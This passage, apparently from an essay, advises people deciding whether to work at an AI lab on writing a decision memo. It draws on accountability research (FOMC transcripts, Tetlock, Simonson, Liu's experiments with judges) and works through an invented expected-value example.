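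The newer members reacted differently in the two main parts of the meeting. In the discussion of the economic situation, for which members prepare over several weeks, they spoke more quantitatively and covered more topics. In the discussion of what to do about interest rates, which Greenspan opened by stating a preference, they interjected less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as better preparation followed by more conformity.

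To compare the two effects, they measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues later discussed. Newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly over Greenspan, so their contributions probably contained more information than before. The researchers conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. This seems plausible, but influence over a meeting's topics doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

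The study is still unusually relevant to applicants because it followed professionals making real decisions over many years with their reputations at stake. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, said that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". An applicant early in their career who plans to publish would probably check facts more carefully, but also criticize well-known people less when they may need those people's help later.

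Some of the economic models that Hansen and colleagues review predict that people who are unsure of their expertise will conform under scrutiny, while people who are confident of it will exaggerate their differences from others to look clever. An established applicant known for independent opinions might therefore publish a more striking argument than they would make in private.

An applicant can try to prepare more thoroughly without conforming as much. They could draft the factual part of the memo, such as what the lab has promised and what the role involves, as if for publication, and show their verdict to only one reader. They could also limit the audience by sharing the whole text privately, as the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger did with a document of his own, though the effect still depends on who receives it.

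### Choosing a reader in a small field

AI safety is a small field, and many of the people best placed to question an applicant have already shown what they think of the labs. The table compares six options and how closely research has tested each. None of the tests involved people choosing a job.

| Reader | What the applicant can guess | Likely effect on the memo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future colleagues | Most are in favour of joining | Drift towards accepting, with milder criticism of the lab | Experiments on known audiences |
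| Critics of the labs | Most are against joining | Drift towards refusing, or a more stubborn case for accepting | Experiments on known audiences, with conflicting results |
| A mixed panel | Its members disagree | A search for an answer to both sides, or delay and vagueness | Some research on conflicting audiences |
| A well-informed outsider | Little about their verdict, perhaps more about their style of argument | More objections considered, with some risk of a safe middle position | Experiments on unknown audiences, though not on outsiders as such |
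| A reader chosen by someone else | Only who might be chosen | Much the same as for an outsider, with better-informed questions | Inferred from the same experiments |
| A text sealed until a set date | Who may read it, but not what they will think by then | More careful checking, and more caution about naming people | Inferred, mainly from the FOMC's five-year delay |

Future colleagues and critics are still worth talking to, since they often know things that nobody else does. An applicant can ask a lab employee how often managers overrule the safety team, or ask a critic which commitments the lab has broken, without promising to justify the final decision to either of them. The risk comes mainly from having to satisfy one of them.

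A well-informed outsider might be a former supervisor in another branch of computer science or a friend who has worked in a different contested industry. Outsiders are fairly easy to find and have little stake in the answer. Their main weakness is that they may accept a doubtful claim about AI because it sounds technical. An applicant could partly correct for this by asking someone in the field to check the facts.

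The most promising option is probably a reader chosen by someone else. The applicant lists perhaps six people whom they respect, who know the field and who hold clearly different views about working at labs. A friend picks one and arranges the conversation, and the applicant learns the name only after finishing the draft. Somebody else also assigned the partner in Tetlock's experiments, so this option is closer to them in that respect than the others are. But here the applicant knows who is on the list. If five of the six work at labs, the applicant can easily guess the reader's likely views, and the arrangement achieves very little.

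It also takes some organising. The friend should choose before the interviews begin, so that the applicant knows from the start that the conversation will happen, and everyone on the list has to agree to keep the memo confidential. Many applicants will reasonably decide that this is too much trouble. They can get part of the benefit by asking one outsider not to reveal any opinion until the draft is finished. Greenspan did the reverse by giving his view at the start of the discussion of interest rates, which is where the newer members became more conformist.

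An advantage of sealing the text is that it makes even familiar readers' views less certain, since somebody writing in 2026 can't know how people will regard the labs in 2031. The FOMC's experience suggests that people still care what readers will think after a five-year delay. But those readers will know how things turned out, so the writer may hedge every claim to look sensible whatever happens. A sealed text also creates accountability only if a particular person has agreed to open it and ask questions.

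If every suitable reader has an obvious view, it seems best to choose two who disagree, arrange to speak to them separately, and finish the draft before hearing from either. This too is an inference, and a divided audience may lead the applicant to write evasively. The applicant can reduce that risk by promising both readers the same document, with a definite answer in it.

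## What to put in the decision memo, with a worked example

The memo's reader can question how the applicant is deciding (process accountability) or wait to see how the decision turns out (outcome accountability). It helps to settle which the reader will do before writing, because each requires a different memo.

### Should readers judge the process or the outcome?

In one of the early experiments that favoured process accountability, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people judge others' attitudes and put probabilities on their answers. Participants who expected to justify their procedure gave more accurate and better calibrated probabilities than those who expected to be evaluated only on accuracy.

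Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested two explanations. People who answer only for results get no guidance on how to achieve them, and they may also feel more stress because part of the result is outside their control. Sluga doubts both explanations in *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Most of the benefits came from experiments that gave process-accountable people hardly any guidance, and the one study that measured stress found similar levels in both groups. Patil and colleagues suspect that courtesy played a part, because process-accountable participants usually expected an interview about their thinking, while many outcome-accountable participants were only offered a bonus.

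De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that the benefit depends on the task. Their participants played marketing managers and predicted how popular phones would be with elderly customers from each phone's colour, size, shape and keyboard. The process group expected to justify how they could tell a phone's popularity, while the outcome group knew that only their accuracy would count. The process group predicted better in the simpler version of the task, where each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity, but lost its advantage in the harder version, where the features mattered in combination. Patil and colleagues report that outcome accountability improved performance on the harder version, but Sluga describes the two groups' accuracy there as very similar.

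Joining a lab resembles the harder version in at least one important way, because the value of some benefits depends on other parts of the job. A higher salary is worth having whatever else the job involves, but access to unreleased models is worth little to a safety researcher who isn't allowed to publish the findings or take them to anyone who could act on them.

Even the result on the simpler version may be weaker than it looked. Sluga repeated that experiment with students from the same pool, after one of the original researchers had checked the materials. The advantage of process accountability was about half as large, and the data were also compatible with no advantage. Process accountability had improved calibration in 1996, but it did not in Sluga's replication. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen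 report one experiment on each kind of task, with the result stated in the title.

Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that process accountability makes people less inclined to put more into a failing project, but this finding has held up less well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. The team followed the original materials as closely as possible, then tried again with a stronger form of accountability.

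Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants. They had to leave out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, whose report lacked the figures needed to calculate an effect size. Across all nine, outcome accountability led by 0.09 of a standard deviation, which was not significantly different from zero. The picture changed when they separated complex tasks from simple ones:

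| Tasks | Experiments | Which did better | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | Neither clearly | 0.09 in favour of outcome (from 0.21 for outcome to 0.03 for process) |
| Complex | 6 | Outcome accountability | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |
| Simple | 3 | Process accountability | 0.96 (0.72 to 1.20) |

The division of tasks into simple and complex is shaky, so it gives only weak support for using outcome accountability in a complex decision like whether to work at an AI lab. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated the tasks, and they scored thinking up new products as the simplest and predicting the popularity of phones as one of the most complex. Results also varied widely within both categories. The list of studies gives the second round of a small business simulation the same group sizes, 207 and 215, as a large forecasting tournament, which looks like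 a copying error. If those numbers went into the calculation, the simulation counted for far more than it should have.

The tournament is the best evidence for outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) followed 1,850 people for ten months as they put probabilities on up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Everyone had the same 90 minutes of training. The researchers then told one group that only accuracy would count, another that only the quality of their process would, and a third that both would count equally.

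Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters' ratings of the written reasons. The measure of accuracy was the *Brier score*, which takes the difference between each possible answer's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and adds up the squares. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.125, because 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

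When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33, where lower is better. The outcome and process groups differed by 0.23 of a standard deviation. Individual forecasters in these two groups did about equally well on early questions, and those in the outcome group did better on later ones. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, but its members were not randomly assigned, so their poor result may have other causes.

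The process group did write more persuasive comments. Other forecasters changed their estimates after reading 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% of the outcome group's. Each change improved the reader's accuracy by about the same amount, whichever group had written the comment. But the process group, which convinced readers most often, was the least accurate of the three groups. A reader may therefore find an applicant's memo convincing even when the judgment behind it is poor.

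An applicant is much like a forecaster answering the first question. The applicant decides once, may wait years for the important results, and never sees what would have happened after a different choice. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their finding holds where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback. Because the outcome group's advantage appeared only after some months of regular feedback, it is weak support for judging an applicant by results.

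For a choice like this, readers should probably judge the decision process at the time, and the applicant should add a few small predictions that can be checked within a year or so. Results from the tournament's mixed group give some support for combining the two. Its individual members were about as accurate as those in the outcome group, and their comments were nearly as persuasive as the process group's.

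The memo's readers should also judge its reasoning before anyone knows how the job went. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, described a heart operation to 692 people online. It would relieve a patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all rated the decision to operate from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure when the physician had decided, and 1.76 and 0.90 when the patient had. Even people who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success. A friend who first reads the memo in 2029 will probably think better of its reasoning if the lab has behaved well.

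### The alternatives and the case for refusing

The memo should start with what the applicant would do instead, because joining is only a good idea if it beats the best available alternative. The alternative should be specific and have a next step, such as a post at a particular university whose group leader has replied to an email. "Independent research" counts only if the applicant knows who would fund it.

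Including a weak alternative in the memo can be worse than including none. Patil and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to justify their procedures showed the *decoy effect*, where a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. For example, an applicant could compare an offer from one lab with an offer from another that pays less and gives no access to unreleased models. The first offer is clearly better, but the comparison doesn't help the applicant decide whether to work at a lab at all.

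The memo should then give the strongest case for refusing. None of these experiments tested this item, but the social contingency model suggests that applicants have a reason to find the best argument against joining if they expect their reader to ask for it. The argument should be specific to this job at this lab, such as "This team's work on reliability will let the company sell its agents to banks six months sooner," so that the applicant can investigate it. A claim like "AI companies are in a race" applies to every offer and is easy to agree with without much thought.

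An applicant can check the case against accepting by showing only that part of the memo to a critic of the labs and asking whether it is the argument they would make. An applicant who has long argued against the labs in public should instead ask someone who works at one to check the case for accepting.

### Expected contribution and expected harm

An applicant who writes "I will help make AI safer" should also write down the steps by which the work is supposed to do that. For example, a researcher might get access to a model before release, find a dangerous behaviour, convince a manager that it matters, and so delay the release until someone fixes it.

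Some evidence suggests that such chains help. RSM, the business school of Erasmus University Rotterdam, describes an experiment in which 83 students made decisions as managers of a clothing retailer. Some expected their reasoning to be evaluated and others did not, and half of each group received a diagram linking causes to effects in a line. The diagram strongly improved their decisions, even though it simplified the real effects. However, an applicant has to draw their own diagram, while the students were given one.

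A chain also makes optimism easier to spot. If each of the four steps has a 70% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed, the whole chain has about a 24% chance. Most people who find each step fairly likely would guess higher.

The memo should also set out the chain of events leading to the expected harm, in as much detail as the expected good. The same researcher's findings might make a model more dependable, so that the company releases it earlier and a competitor cuts its own testing to keep up. The memo should count both the good and the harm as differences from what would happen if the next candidate took the job. Applicants often dismiss the harm by saying that the lab would hire somebody else anyway, but if so, that person would also make much of the same contribution.

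### Facts that would change the answer

The applicant should also list findings that would reverse the decision, with a threshold where possible. "If fewer than half of recent hires got the access they were promised, I will refuse" is better than "access is important to me", because a reader can ask what the applicant found out. The applicant can also use the list to see which questions to ask the lab before replying.

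Some of these facts may settle the decision on their own. For example, an applicant might refuse any contract that forbids public criticism of the company after leaving, however good the rest of the offer. Sluga reviews research showing that a rule which uses only the most reliable clue that separates two options often predicts new cases as well as, or better than, a method that weighs everything. Sluga also suggests that people who have to justify themselves may avoid simple rules because the rules can look crude beside a careful weighing of twelve considerations.

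A longer memo can also contain more irrelevant material. Hoffmann and colleagues note in a 2017 working paper that participants in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's study who were accountable for their decision process took in more relevant information, but also more that was irrelevant. The memo can usually omit a consideration that could not change the decision.

### Personal motives

Salary, equity, prestige and the wish to work with friends can all influence the choice, and so can the wish to keep the respect of friends who dislike the labs. The memo should list these motives separately from the expected contribution. Wanting a higher salary is a good reason to take a job, but it shouldn't raise the applicant's estimate of how much good the work will do.

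This is also where asking about the process may help most. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which participants made simulated investments for a client. Those who expected to explain how they decided took fewer of the risks that would profit themselves and probably cost the client money than those who expected to explain the likely outcome of their choice. An applicant who holds equity while others bear the risks of the technology is in a loosely similar position.

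The reader can usefully ask whether the applicant would still accept the lab's offer if it paid the same as their best alternative. If not, the applicant may still decide to join, but should not tell others that they did so mainly to reduce risk.

### A dated forecast

The last item is a prediction with a probability and a date, such as "a 70% chance that I will have access to unreleased models by 30 September 2027". It makes the applicant accountable for one result that arrives fairly soon, and the date leaves less room to redefine success later. The prediction should be about something the applicant will be free to disclose, so that the reader can check it.

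The Brier score, where lower is better, suits this because it rewards honesty. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and writes 70% will score 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it does not, so given their belief, their expected score is 0.42. If they write 90% to sound committed, they will score 0.02 or 1.62, and their expected score worsens to 0.50.

A single forecast is very weak evidence of anyone's judgment, since a well-founded 70% forecast still fails three times in ten. Five or six are better, on questions such as whether the team will publish a critical result, whether the manager who made the offer will still be there, and whether the company will keep a particular safety commitment. Six is still few compared with the number in the tournament, but within a year the results may show the applicant that they were too optimistic about the lab in general.

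### A worked case

Ruth, an invented researcher, has an offer from a lab to study its models before release. Her best alternative is a job at a non-profit that tests models after release. She scores each option in units of good done, leaving out any benefit to herself. Joining the lab is worth 10 units if she gets the access it promised and 2 if she does not. In setting the 2, she has already allowed for the chance she would leave early. The non-profit job is worth 6.

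If *p* is the chance that she gets access, joining is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*. This equals 6, the break-even value, when *p* is 50%. Each additional ten percentage points of *p* adds 0.8 units.

Ruth asks around and learns that, of the last ten people the lab promised such access, seven received it within six months. She therefore puts the chance at 70%, which makes joining worth 7.6 units, 1.6 more than the non-profit.

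So far she has left out the harm her work might do. If it does the same expected harm with or without access, she can subtract that from the total:

| Chance of access | No added harm | 0.8 units of harm | 1.6 units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

If the chance of access is 70%, an expected 1.6 units of added harm, such as a 16% chance of doing 10 units, would erase the advantage of joining. Ruth guesses that the expected harm is between 0.5 and 2 units, so joining is worth between 5.6 and 7.1 units. The value of the alternative falls within that range.

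She can use the arithmetic to choose what to investigate next, though it doesn't settle her decision. Raising the chance of access from 70% to 75% changes the total by only 0.4 units, while her uncertainty about harm spans 1.5 units. She would do better to spend her remaining week asking how the company has used the team's earlier findings than asking three more people about access.

The value of the alternative matters just as much. If the non-profit job were worth 8, Ruth would need a 75% chance of access to break even by joining, and she should refuse even before counting any harm. If she had compared the offer with a poor alternative worth 3, she would have needed only a 12.5% chance, and almost any offer would have passed.

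She can also calculate the value of knowing about access before she decides. Leaving harm aside, if she could find out for certain, she would join the lab if she would have access and go to the non-profit if she wouldn't. That is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6, or 8.8 units, compared with 7.6 if she joins without knowing, so certainty is worth up to 1.2 units. A written commitment from the lab would give her less than certainty, but getting one could easily be worth an awkward email and a two-week delay.

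All these numbers are guesses, and Ruth could adjust them until they gave the answer she wanted. They are useful mainly because they give a reader something definite to question.

### Two drafts by the same person

Suppose Ruth writes this memo before replying to the offer. She lists seven reasons for joining, five against and two neutral observations. Her balance index, the share of all listed thoughts that fall on the side with more reasons, is 7 out of 14, or 0.50.

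Now suppose she says yes on the phone first and writes the memo that weekend. She lists ten reasons for, one against and one neutral observation, so her index is 10 out of 12, or 0.83.

| | Before replying | After a verbal yes |
|---|---|---|
| For, against, neutral | 7, 5, 2 | 10, 1, 1 |
| Balance index | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Chance of access | 70%, from ten earlier hires | 90%, because the manager seemed sincere |
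| Value of joining before harm | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Comparison | The non-profit job | Staying in her current job |
| Expected harm | 0.5 to 2 units | "Somebody else would do it anyway" |

The drafts are invented, so they illustrate the research without adding to it. The most important difference between them is probably the estimated chance of access. Ruth raises it from 70% to 90% without new evidence, which doubles the advantage of joining over the non-profit, from 1.6 to 3.2 units. The balance index would be the same if she had left the estimate at 70%.

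The index is also easy to manipulate. Ruth might reread the late draft, notice that it looks one-sided, and add eight objections, such as the long commute, the noisy office and having to learn a new programming tool. She would then have ten reasons for, nine against and one neutral. Her index would be 10 out of 20, or 0.50, the same as for the earlier draft, even though she had not reconsidered anything. Adding eight neutral remarks about the company's history instead would have the same effect.

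An honest writer can also score worse after tidying a draft. If Ruth merged the five objections in her early draft into two longer ones, her index would rise from 0.50 to 0.64, because 7 of 11 thoughts would favour joining. Her argument would be the same and perhaps easier to follow.

An applicant who has read about the index has a reason to manipulate it, unlike the people in the 1989 experiment, who did not know that anyone would calculate it. The index may still be useful as a private warning, because a score of 0.83 should prompt Ruth to ask what she has left out. She should not aim for a low score, and a reader should not be impressed by one.

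A better test is to cross out each objection in turn and see whether the estimate changes. Removing the long commute changes none of Ruth's numbers, but removing the fact that three of the last ten hires never got timely access raises the chance of access from 70% to 100% and adds 2.4 units to her estimate for joining. The reader can do the same with the reasons in favour. Several of Ruth's ten may depend on access to unreleased models, so they would all fail if the lab broke its promise.

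## How writing out reasons can make the choice worse

Ruth's long commute didn't distort her estimate, because none of her numbers depended on it. Other irrelevant details can shift a judgment, and expecting to explain the judgment can make this worse. This happens even when people learn early that they will have to explain and don't know their listener's views, two conditions that otherwise seem to help.

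### Irrelevant details

In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), 160 undergraduates read short descriptions of two people. They predicted the grade average of Robert, a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and rated how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser.

Some participants read only facts relevant to the prediction. Others also read details that at least 80% of students in an earlier test had judged worthless for making it, such as that Robert played tennis or racquetball a few times a month or that David liked to tell jokes. Such details tend to pull predictions towards the average, which psychologists call the *dilution effect*. One explanation is that people judge by resemblance. A student who studies three hours a week closely resembles their idea of someone with poor grades, but less so if the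 student is also cheerful and honest and plays tennis.

Half the participants learned before reading anything that they would have a taped interview about how they used the information. The others answered anonymously. The table shows how far the average prediction was from the midpoint that participants were told to use if they had no useful information (a grade average of 3.0 for Robert and 6 on an 11-point scale for David).

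| | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant details added |
|---|---|---|
| Robert, anonymous | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Robert, accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| David, anonymous | 2.35 | 1.45 |
| David, accountable | 2.55 | 0.45 |

The irrelevant details shrank the anonymous participants' predictions by about 45% for Robert and 38% for David, and the accountable participants' predictions by about 82% in both cases.

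When the extra facts really did point the same way, the accountable participants made more extreme predictions than the anonymous ones, so they were not simply being cautious. They seem to have worked harder on everything they read without getting better at telling which of it was useful. One thought that Robert's never having dated anyone for longer than two months was a sign of emotional instability, and therefore of poor grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness showed superficiality.

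This is a problem for anyone who treats integrative complexity as a sign of good judgment. Among participants who read the irrelevant details, the accountable ones wrote more complex impressions of Robert (2.10 compared with 1.50), and more complex impressions tended to go with weaker predictions. A memo that gives some weight to each of fourteen considerations may score high on complexity and still be worse than one that relies on two.

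Tetlock and Boettger raise an objection to their own interpretation. People rarely mention irrelevant facts in ordinary conversation, so participants could reasonably assume that the experimenter had included the detail about tennis for a reason. If this explains the effect, applicants who collect their own facts may be less vulnerable than the students were. But applicants get many of their facts from recruiters, who have their own reasons for choosing what to mention.

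Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a lab would delay a release if its safety team asked. The best evidence is that managers overruled the team on two of the last three occasions, which might suggest a one in three chance of a delay. The applicant then writes in a memo that the team's leader has published widely, that the interviewers asked thoughtful questions, and that the chief executive sounded sincere on a podcast. After writing this, the applicant raises the estimate to 50%. These details may all be true, but they have led the applicant to give much too little weight to the record of past decisions.

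The applicant could adapt the researchers' screening method as a safeguard by giving a friend a list of the facts, without the conclusion, and asking whether each one makes a delay more likely, less likely or neither. Before making an estimate, the applicant would drop the facts that do neither and keep the rest, since a second or third relevant fact should change the estimate. Nobody seems to have tested this as a remedy, but it takes ten minutes and the friend needs no special knowledge of AI.

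### The option that is easiest to defend

Someone who has to give reasons may start looking for the option with the best reasons, which is not always the best option. Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher, studied this in 1989 by having people choose between consumer products. He found that two effects tended to be stronger among participants who expected to justify their choices to others: the decoy effect, also called the *attraction effect*, and the *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when it falls between two extremes.

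Either pattern gives people a reason they can state. Beating the decoy on everything is a good argument for an option, even if nobody would have picked the decoy, and a middle option is hard to criticize from either side.

An applicant might be choosing between a highly paid job making a lab's models more capable, a job testing the same lab's models for dangerous behaviour, and a university post. The testing job looks like a sensible compromise, and a memo justifying it will be easy to write. The applicant can check whether it appeals because it is the middle option by crossing out the first job and comparing the other two again. If the university post now looks better, the first job was affecting the decision even though the applicant never wanted it.

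Sometimes the easiest option to defend is to change nothing. Tetlock and Boettger reported in 1994 that accountability strengthens people's preference for the status quo when change would create victims. So someone with a decent job elsewhere who thinks working at a lab could contribute to serious harm may find staying easier to defend than joining, even if they think joining would do more good overall. Similarly, a lab employee might find it harder to defend leaving a team that depends on them.

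Liu's *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016) describes experiments with working judges in China that may show a similar shift. In one case, a poor man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hit someone, who then lost more income than the man could easily repay. The law required full compensation, while sympathy favoured a smaller award. Liu had some judges write their reasons before deciding and others decide first. In the first group, 24 of 37 judges awarded full compensation, compared with 14 of 44 in the second.

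Liu interprets this as careful thought overcoming an emotional reaction. But full compensation was also the easiest award to justify in writing, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A research profile on Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial decision making* page reports a similar result: judges who wrote justifications relied more on formal legal norms and less on discretionary decisions based on fairness.

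For judges this may well be an improvement, because their job is to follow the law. Applicants have no equivalent, except whatever their own circle treats as a rule, such as "take the job with the highest expected impact" or "never help a lab make its models more capable". They can make this pressure easier to notice if, before starting the memo, they write one line on what they would do if nobody ever asked about their choice. If they reach a different conclusion in the memo, they should identify the fact or argument that changed their answer.

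### Reasons that are hard to put into words

An applicant may come away from a day at a lab feeling uneasy without being able to say why. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler argued in 1991 that asking people for reasons can push such feelings aside. People write down reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, which may have little to do with why they like or dislike something. They then adjust their preferences to fit what they wrote.

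In a well-known experiment, students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams agreed fairly well with those of expert tasters (an average correlation of 0.55). Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed with the experts much less (0.11). In a second experiment, students chose college courses, which is somewhat closer to choosing a job. Students who analysed their reasons and students who rated every feature of every course both made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. Rating so many features seemed to make the courses look more alike.

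Disagreeing with experts about jam may not be a mistake, since students can reasonably have different tastes. Wilson and colleagues partly addressed this objection in 1993 by letting students choose a poster to take home. Some weeks later, students who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied with their posters than those who had not.

Later findings are mixed. Liu cites an experiment by McMackin and Slovic (2000) in which deliberation also harmed performance on an aesthetic task. But Liu also cites Sieck and Yates (1997) as evidence that intuition does not always do better. In their experiments, people who wrote out their thinking were less influenced by how the problem was worded. Liu concludes that the danger mainly concerns matters of taste and personal satisfaction, and is not directly relevant to analytical tasks such as judging a case.

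Joining a lab involves both kinds of question. Whether the safety team's findings have ever delayed a release is a factual matter, and an applicant who has to write down the evidence will probably judge it better. Whether the applicant would enjoy working for this manager is much more like a matter of taste, such as which jam they prefer. An applicant who treats the two questions the same way might write two careful pages on the lab's influence and one sentence saying that the manager "seems highly competent", despite having dreaded each of their conversations.

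It therefore seems sensible to record feelings before explaining them. After each visit or interview, the applicant could rate from 0 to 10 how much they would like to work with the people they met, and copy the ratings into the memo without giving reasons. The memo's reader should not ask for any. A charming recruiter or an early preference for one lab can still sway these ratings, so they are better evidence of whether the applicant will be happy than of whether the lab is responsible. If low ratings recur, the applicant will probably learn more from another day with the team than from another page of analysis.

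### Biases that survive the writing

Writing out reasons can also leave a bias as strong as before while giving it a respectable explanation. The most direct evidence on this, from Liu's main experiment, is more favourable to writing than one might expect.

Liu gave 145 judges in Zhejiang province a case in which three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them and hit the motorcycle, and one of the men died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or gone too far, and what sentence she should receive. Some also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, so the bribe should not have influenced this case.

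Some judges decided straight away, others wrote their reasons first, and a third group had to wait one minute before deciding. The table gives the average sentences in years.

| | No bribe mentioned | Bribe mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided straight away | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Waited one minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons first removed about three-quarters of the difference, and so did waiting for a minute. But each group had only about 24 judges. The effect of writing on the bias was only marginally significant, and the evidence for waiting was slightly weaker. The effects on verdicts, as opposed to sentences, were not statistically significant. Liu (2018) draws the same conclusions about writing and waiting in the published version, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*

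The judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions (64% on average, compared with 72% for those who decided straight away). Liu thinks this reflects a conflict between their first reaction and their reasoning. If an applicant feels less sure after writing a memo, that doesn't necessarily mean the exercise has failed.

Writing made judges less sensitive to an irrelevant fact, whereas accountability had made students more sensitive to irrelevant details about Robert. One likely reason for the difference is that the judges knew which facts the law allowed them to consider. Liu also gave them a theft case in which some read that the defendant had a previous conviction, which the law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. The conviction added about a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote reasons first. Writing seems to have helped them apply a rule they already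 had, while the students had no rule for deciding whether tennis mattered.

If that is right, applicants need to decide which facts may count towards which question before they start writing their arguments, for example by listing salary separately from the contribution they expect to make. This is an inference from two quite different experiments, but it fits the evidence better than a general claim that writing makes people more or less biased.

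The order in which people decide and write also matters. Liu describes an experiment by Spamann and colleagues in which judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict. The judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant, but their reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character, so a reader could not have found the bias by checking whether the opinions were well argued. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, likewise found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased decision.

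Similarly, an applicant might accept a job largely because a close friend works there, then write a memo about the lab's research culture that doesn't mention the friend. A reader who knows the applicant well can ask, "Would you be considering this lab if she worked somewhere else?"

Having someone else write the reasons appears to be worse than writing them oneself. In an experiment in Liu's 2018 article, judges delegated the writing, as some judges do to law clerks, and this reinforced their biases. Language models now make delegation very easy. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen where judges make an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judges revise the result. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last.

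An applicant who tells a chatbot "I'm leaning towards accepting, help me write up my reasons" is following much the same procedure. The result will probably be better written than the applicant's own draft, and may include objections the applicant has never seriously considered. The applicant would be safer writing the first draft alone and then asking the model what is missing, without revealing which way they are leaning. Liu's experiment did not involve language models, so how much they would strengthen a bias is unknown, but the applicant loses little by writing first.

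### The evidence from 266 experiments

The evidence for these failures comes from a few studies. The broadest survey is *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019), which reviews 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. It groups the results into effects on people's decisions, behavior and outcomes, and the effects of different kinds of accountability.

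The reviewers conclude that accountability has many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour, though some kinds also do harm. This is more positive than Tetlock's remark that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The two views are partly compatible, because people can put in more effort without reaching a better answer. The effect the reviewers found most often was that accountable people took longer to decide. In Liu's experiment, a compulsory extra minute seemed to help, but Tetlock and Boettger's students put their extra effort into interpreting an irrelevant detail about tennis.

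The reviewers' method also limits what the totals can show. According to Aleksovska and colleagues' supplement, they scored each test of an effect as 1 if positive, −1 if negative and 0 if there was no effect, then averaged the scores. Two positive results and one null result would give 0.67. An experiment with 40 participants therefore counts as much as one with 400, and a tiny benefit counts as much as a large one. A small study that misses a real effect also pulls the average towards zero.

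The supplement lists 26 tests of decision quality, the outcome that matters most to an applicant. About nine in ten of the experiments did not measure it. Many of the 211 articles are about auditors, negotiators, managers rating employees, or people choosing products.

The evidence comes from more than one group of researchers. Tetlock is an author of only 13 of the articles, and these include experiments in which accountability did harm and others in which it helped. But the review stops in 2016, so it misses several later studies that found weaker effects or none, including Ploger's thesis and the failed attempt to replicate Simonson and Staw's work on failing projects. An updated count would probably be somewhat less favourable.

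The reviewers warn that findings from behavioural experiments do not always apply to public administration, the field they were writing for. Hall (2015), a review of research on accountability at work, also says that much about accountability remains unknown. A career decision that takes months and affects the applicant's income and friendships probably differs from most of these experiments at least as much as the work of a government office does.

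### Whether to write at all

An applicant who writes nothing could still make these mistakes. Expecting to explain themselves made people more swayed by irrelevant details and more drawn to the defensible option, and applicants to AI labs will usually have to explain their choice to somebody. Preparing for that conversation in their heads could have the same effect, and they would have no draft in which to find the mistakes. Participants who stayed anonymous also showed the dilution effect, although less strongly.

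The jam and poster experiments are the best argument against writing out reasons, because analysing reasons caused harm even without an audience. They mainly count against explaining one's tastes. If an applicant has offers from two similar safety teams and only needs to know which one they would enjoy more, spending a day with each team is probably more useful than writing a memo. A memo is probably also of little use to someone who has firmly decided and is writing only to feel better about it.

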